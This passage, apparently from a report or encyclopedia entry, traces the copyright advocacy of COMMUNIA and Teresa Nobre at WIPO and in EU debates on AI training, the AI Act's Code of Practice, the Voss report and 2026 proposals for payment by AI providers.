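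Nobre's *Finally, Something to Look Forward to at WIPO* (2023) describes a change at the session that March. The EU still rejected a binding treaty but was willing to discuss non-binding guidance, although France tried to soften even that offer. COMMUNIA told delegates it was wondering whether to come back after years of leaving "empty handed", and read out Ingvarsson's account of the glass cage. On the last day, the committee approved the African Group's proposal for a work programme on exceptions. Nobre suggested that Ingvarsson's words "perhaps" made a difference, but the EU had announced its new position earlier in the week.

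She also objected to the draft broadcasting treaty, which would have let countries give broadcasters a right over recordings of their signal, in addition to any rights in the programmes. A broadcaster that holds the only good copy of an old film could then control recordings of its broadcast even after the film's copyright had expired. The treaty's drafters replied that broadcasters needed an incentive to show such works. COMMUNIA asked why anyone would need an incentive to use public domain material and, according to Nobre, got no answer.

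Nobre mentions generative AI only at the start of the article, where she calls it the "scene-stealer" of copyright debates in Brussels. She wanted to draw experts' attention back to Geneva, and did not argue that the committee's work would settle the question of AI training. Ingvarsson's project connects the two subjects more closely, because he hoped to train a computer to recognise book reviews. He needed both the right to copy newspapers for training and a way to access them from Gothenburg.

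Authors and publishers resisted the case for broader exceptions. The European Writers' Council's *WIPO SCCR 46* (2025) carried the headline "educational crises cannot be solved via copyright law". *2026 Interventions to Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights* (2026), from STM, the trade association of academic publishers, criticised the idea that copyright is an obstacle to overcome. The EU continued to stress existing treaties and the role of licensing.

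COMMUNIA tried to narrow the dispute. In *SCCR/48* (2026), a May statement by COMMUNIA, an unnamed speaker said that many key elements of the African Group's proposal rested on principles already found in EU law. The proposal also had much in common with a document from the United States. In *Work on L&Es greenlighted at WIPO*, Hackett (2026) reported for the library organisation EIFL that member states agreed at the end of the session to begin work on a text. The chair was to prepare an informal document for the next meeting, with exceptions for preservation as its first topic. Many organisations had campaigned for this, and the record does not show how much influence COMMUNIA had.

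### Few cases in court

COMMUNIA's staff profile also announced that Nobre would lead its strategic litigation, meaning court cases chosen to clarify or change the law. The documented results are modest. Around 2021, COMMUNIA joined a case in Paris as a third party, together with Wikimedia France and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. The artist Cosmo Wenman had asked the Musée Rodin for its 3D scans of Rodin's public-domain sculptures. France's commission on access to administrative documents sided with him, but the museum did not release the scans, so he sued. COMMUNIA's announcement about the case does not mention Nobre, and she may not yet have been in charge of litigation.

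The following year COMMUNIA welcomed the Court of Justice's ruling on Article 17 of the DSM Directive, which makes large platforms responsible for what users upload. Poland had brought the case. COMMUNIA (2022) said the judgment confirmed its view that automatic filters may block only manifestly infringing uploads.

In its report for 2024, COMMUNIA wrote that it had found few opportunities for litigation and would only monitor and support one case. It had commissioned two legal studies to help it choose cases, one on Italian restrictions on public-domain heritage and one on publishers' duties to provide access. Both proved more useful for its campaign for a Digital Knowledge Act, a proposed EU law for libraries, schools, universities and archives, than for choosing cases.

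Nobre argued for that law in *The Case for a EU Digital Knowledge Act* (2025), where she noted that none of the EU's recent digital laws was written mainly for these institutions. COMMUNIA's proposal would require publishers to license digital works to these institutions on fair terms. It would also protect the institutions and their staff from paying damages when they acted in good faith.

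## AI training and the copyright rules of the AI Act

COMMUNIA set out its position on AI training in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Its *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine* recommends that the EU keep both text and data mining (TDM) exceptions, including the opt-out for commercial uses, and require developers of generative AI to disclose their training data.

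The case for the opt-out was practical. AI models learn from works by a vast number of people, many of whom don't actively manage their rights. If developers needed permission for every work, they could not use these people's works. An opt-out keeps such works available, while owners who object to AI training can still refuse it or negotiate a licence.

A second statement followed in October 2023, the day before EU negotiators met to discuss the AI Act. In Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), the two organisations asked for transparency about all training data, whether or not it is protected by copyright, and for lighter duties on small companies, non-commercial developers and open-source projects. They opposed requiring developers to list every item in their training data, which they considered impractical and unnecessary for opt-outs.

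This is hard to reconcile with the April paper, in which COMMUNIA wanted creators to know which of their works developers had used. An author can opt out without knowing that, but she can hardly check whether a developer respected her opt-out with only a general description of the data.

### Two duties for model providers

The AI Act imposes two copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Article 53(1)(c) requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

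The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), providers should list all large public datasets, name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and give the period of collection. They should also list the top 10% of the internet domains they took data from. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

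In September 2024 COMMUNIA had asked for something similar, including a weighted list of the top domains. Civil society groups and rightholders later pressed for a complete list, while AI companies opposed naming any domains.

The Code of Practice deals mainly with the first duty. Independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and companies may sign it to show they comply with the Act. COMMUNIA joined the working group on transparency and copyright. Its response to the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), lists Nobre as the association's contact, as does its response to the second. The contact's job was to collect the organisation's views, so the listing does not show how much of the text she wrote.

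### Output filters and lawful imitation

The first draft encouraged model providers to require that companies building services on their models take measures against repeatedly generating output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. COMMUNIA wanted the whole provision removed because it expected companies to comply by installing filters.

Its main argument was that AI output resembling an existing work does not necessarily infringe copyright. Two people can create similar works independently, and copyright does not protect an artist's style. Even a close copy may be lawful if an exception covers it. If a pupil asks a chatbot for a parody of a famous poem, or for a few of its lines to discuss in class, the answer will resemble the poem. A filter can detect the resemblance, but it cannot distinguish parody, quotation or teaching from piracy. COMMUNIA had seen the same problem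 with platforms' upload filters.

EU law treats a private copy as a reproduction, so it is lawful only if an exception for private copying applies. COMMUNIA's December 2024 post *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* therefore went too far in stating that making a close copy for private consumption infringes no exclusive right.

COMMUNIA also argued that Article 53(1)(c) does not concern output. This is debatable, because the article mentions opt-outs "in particular" but requires a policy that covers EU copyright law in general, which can also apply to what a model generates. COMMUNIA's point about open-source models was stronger. Anyone can download and pass on such a model, so its developers have no contract through which to control later users.

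### Opting out

A website can use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The first draft required signatories to obey these files but only to make "best efforts" to comply with other ways of opting out. COMMUNIA thought robots.txt was a poor choice for the main standard.

A football fan who posts a match photo on a news site cannot use robots.txt to opt out of AI training, because only the site's operator can edit that file. If other sites copy the photo, their own robots.txt files apply to those copies. The file is also of little use for music and films, which people mostly distribute in other ways. It works crawler by crawler, so a site's operator cannot use it to refuse AI training in general. The operator may not know which crawlers exist or what each one is for, and some collect pages for both search engines and AI.

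COMMUNIA wanted signatories of the GPAI Code of Practice to respect every standardised machine-readable opt-out, including those attached to individual files. The chair of the working group replied that robots.txt was the only international standard available. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) answers that the DSM Directive doesn't mention an international standard and requires only that the opt-out be machine-readable.

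The first draft did not specify what happens when an author opts out after a company has used the work. COMMUNIA argued that the company must remove all copies from its datasets and stop using the work to train new models, but should not have to make an existing model "unlearn" it. It also argued that companies should publish their training dates, so that authors know which models a new opt-out can still affect.

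COMMUNIA gave two reasons for this limit. It said that removing a work from a trained model was not technically feasible, and that if the model contained no copies, all the copying that copyright restricts ended with training. The first reason holds only if retraining does not count as removal, since a company could, at great expense, train the model again without the work. The second is weaker where a model has memorised a work closely enough to reproduce it.

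### Datasets and the piracy watch list

Under the first draft, signatories also had to check the copyright compliance of datasets before contracting for them. COMMUNIA pointed out that people who publish a dataset under a free licence do not negotiate with each user, and that model providers cannot pass their own duties on to these publishers. It wanted model providers to remain responsible for finding opt-outs in such data.

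Another measure encouraged signatories not to crawl sites on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. Commission staff compile the list from stakeholders' reports. It has no legal effect and contains no findings that a site has broken the law. COMMUNIA objected that the Code would in practice treat accusations as proof.

### What changed in the final Code

The second draft came out in December 2024, the third in March 2025 and the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. The table tracks COMMUNIA's main requests, some of which it first made in *WG 1* (2025), its January response to the second draft.

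| Subject | What COMMUNIA asked | What happened by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Filters in services built on a model | Remove the measure | The second draft left it out |
| Similar output from the model itself | Remove the measure | Signatories must use proportionate safeguards against output that reproduces training content "in an infringing manner" |
| Ban on infringing uses in a model's terms | Remove it, partly because open-source providers cannot impose it | The ban stays, but open-source providers need only alert users in the documentation |
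| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | Give all standardised methods equal force | Signatories must comply with methods that standards bodies adopt, or that are widely used and agreed in an EU process |
| Datasets from third parties | Clarify the rules for open datasets and keep the model provider responsible | The final text has no separate duty to check datasets |
| Piracy watch list | Delete the reference | The second draft left it out |
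| Lawful access to works | Delete a promise of "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it | The third draft replaced it with a promise not to bypass technical protection |
| Public information about opt-outs | Require providers to publish their crawlers, the opt-out methods they respect and the piracy sites they exclude | The Code only encourages a public summary of the copyright policy |

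COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that the experts had "finally answered our calls" on opt-outs, but rightholders had made the same demand. AI companies had also opposed the measure on filters, and every group of stakeholders had criticised the dataset duties. COMMUNIA got much of what it wanted, but we cannot tell how much its own efforts contributed.

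COMMUNIA's clearest defeat was on transparency. Rightholders also supported public disclosure, but AI companies did not, and a voluntary code can require only what they are willing to accept. COMMUNIA called the result a missed opportunity. Its success on opt-outs was also limited, because new methods need approval from a standards body or an agreement at EU level. In its 2026 follow-up, the Commission was still working with stakeholders to find methods they could agree on. It was also finishing a study of a central opt-out register, another idea COMMUNIA had supported in 2024.

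Many rightholders found the approach too weak. The Society of Audiovisual Authors' *EU Commission call for evidence on EU copyright rules* (2026) argues that the AI Act and its implementing measures left most rightholders with neither control over their works nor payment. Earlier, according to COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, rightholders had also feared that promising only "reasonable" efforts to ensure lawful access would lower their existing protection. COMMUNIA opposed the same phrase because it might narrow the TDM exception.

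### The Voss report

The European Parliament took up these complaints while the Code was still unfinished. Axel Voss, a German member, wrote the *Draft report on Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2025) for its legal affairs committee. It was an own-initiative report, which does not change the law or oblige the Commission to propose anything.

In *A first look into the JURI draft report on copyright and AI*, Nobre and Nielbock (2025) supported much of the draft report, including standard opt-outs, a central register and the proposal that purely AI-generated content should stay in the public domain. They noted a gap in the law on this last point, because most related rights, such as those of record producers, do not require originality as copyright does. A company might therefore hold exclusive rights in AI output that nobody created.

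Voss wanted the Commission to make AI providers start paying immediately for their use of protected works, as an interim measure until the EU could pass a reform. Nobre and Nielbock did not see how the interim payment could be introduced without its own reform. They did not reject payment, but objected that only creators and other rightholders would receive it. They argued that AI companies also rely on vast public resources, so the money should support "the entire information ecosystem".

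Nobre and Nielbock also opposed requiring an itemised list of every protected work in the training data. Copyright arises without registration, and a web page often does not name the owner of its pictures, so a developer could not compile a reliable list. They preferred that developers publish how they comply with opt-outs. Voss proposed that if a developer failed to disclose its data fully, the law should presume that it had used the work in question, with no chance to prove otherwise. Nobre and Nielbock called a presumption "a reasonable demand" but wanted it to apply under different conditions.

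Their most serious objection was to the claim that the TDM exceptions do not currently cover generative AI. Voss wanted to close this supposed gap with a new or wider exception. His proposal implies that developers, including researchers, have been training their models unlawfully, a problem that people who favour exceptions might overlook.

By January 2026 members of the committee had amended the draft on several of these points, making the presumption rebuttable and protecting lawful output such as quotation and parody. COMMUNIA's *INI on copyright and generative AI* (2026) still recommends rejecting the draft, mainly because of a new demand that press and news media have "full control" over AI uses of their content. COMMUNIA saw no reason to give the press stronger rights than other authors. The committee adopted the report two days later, and COMMUNIA then urged Parliament to correct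 the wording on the press before the final vote.

Parliament adopted the resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*.

The European Parliament's resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) stops short of recognising that the text and data mining (TDM) exceptions apply to AI training, although COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) welcomes it for doing so. The resolution's first paragraph notes "ambiguities" in how the directive applies to generative AI, and the preamble lists the lawfulness of training among the key legal questions. The resolution does criticise AI companies for ignoring TDM opt-outs, which makes sense only if the TDM rules apply, but that is an inference, and a court would find little in the text to rely on.

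COMMUNIA also read the passage on the press as stricter than its wording requires. It warned that news media might have to give explicit consent before anyone could train AI on their content. However, the resolution bases the press's control over training on the possibility "to exclude such use", which is an opt-out. It requires express consent for uses beyond training, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up current articles to write an answer. This requirement would still be a large change, but it would mainly affect AI search and news summaries.

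### The case for payment and consent

The main problem for authors is competition from AI models. A novelist or composer may lose commissions to a model trained on their work, without having agreed to the training or received anything for it. The preamble to the resolution warns that cheap imitations could drive creators out of work and reduce the supply of human writing, music and art. GESAC's *European Parliament's committee calls for legislative intervention to protect authors' rights*, a press release from the European authors' societies, calls for a law that would require AI services to disclose more, presume that they have used authors' works, and create a working market for licences.

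News publishers' more immediate complaint is that when a chatbot summarises an article, fewer people visit the newspaper's site, and the publisher loses advertising and subscriptions. News Media Europe's *Call for Evidence* (2026) presents publishers' control over their content as a condition for independent journalism. Opt-outs do not fully prevent these losses, because a summary can draw readers away whether or not the developer trained a model on the article.

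COMMUNIA's argument about unmanaged works is a good reason not to require individual permission for training, but it is not a reason to oppose payment. The private copying levy already pays authors without requiring their permission, and Nobre herself suggested a levy on internet use in 2012. In June 2026 COMMUNIA (2026) asked the Commission to explore ways to make commercial AI systems contribute to the information sources they depend on. By then, COMMUNIA and the authors' societies both wanted AI companies to pay, but they disagreed about who should get the money and whether authors' permission should come first.

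### Pressure for new rules in late 2026

The Commission began preparing legislation in spring 2026. Its consultation drew hundreds of responses before it closed in June, according to *Industry weighs in on EU copyright reform* (Clarke-Williams, 2026). COMMUNIA's *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026) says that public-interest AI projects still lack clarity about the TDM exceptions, three years after the association called the legal framework clear. Case C-250/25 before the Court of Justice may settle how Article 4 applies to AI, but it was still pending when the Commission replied to Parliament.

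On 17 November 2026, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that 11 governments wanted the Commission to propose new legislation. Three days later the group had grown to 15, including France, Poland and Spain. Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026) reported that they asked for fair payment, more transparency about training data and better enforcement, but also wanted AI companies to keep lawful access to protected works. In early December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that 13 countries backed a German-led call for payment.

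*Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) draws on press reports to describe a more detailed plan that Germany also had. AI providers would pay when their systems generate content in the EU, even if nobody could recognise a particular work in the result. Authors would not have to prove that a company used their work, which they often cannot do when they sue over training. The plan would also avoid the risk that a court applies foreign law because the training took place abroad. The German justice minister cited a Munich case in which the court applied US law to training in the United States.

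Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to rightholders who let developers train on their works for free. Those who opt out would negotiate their own licences. Developers could still use works whose owners have not opted out, as COMMUNIA has wanted since 2023. But the plan as reported gives no share to libraries, archives or online encyclopaedias, which belong to the information ecosystem that Nobre and Nielbock wanted to support. The Commission plans to present its legislative package in the second quarter of 2027.
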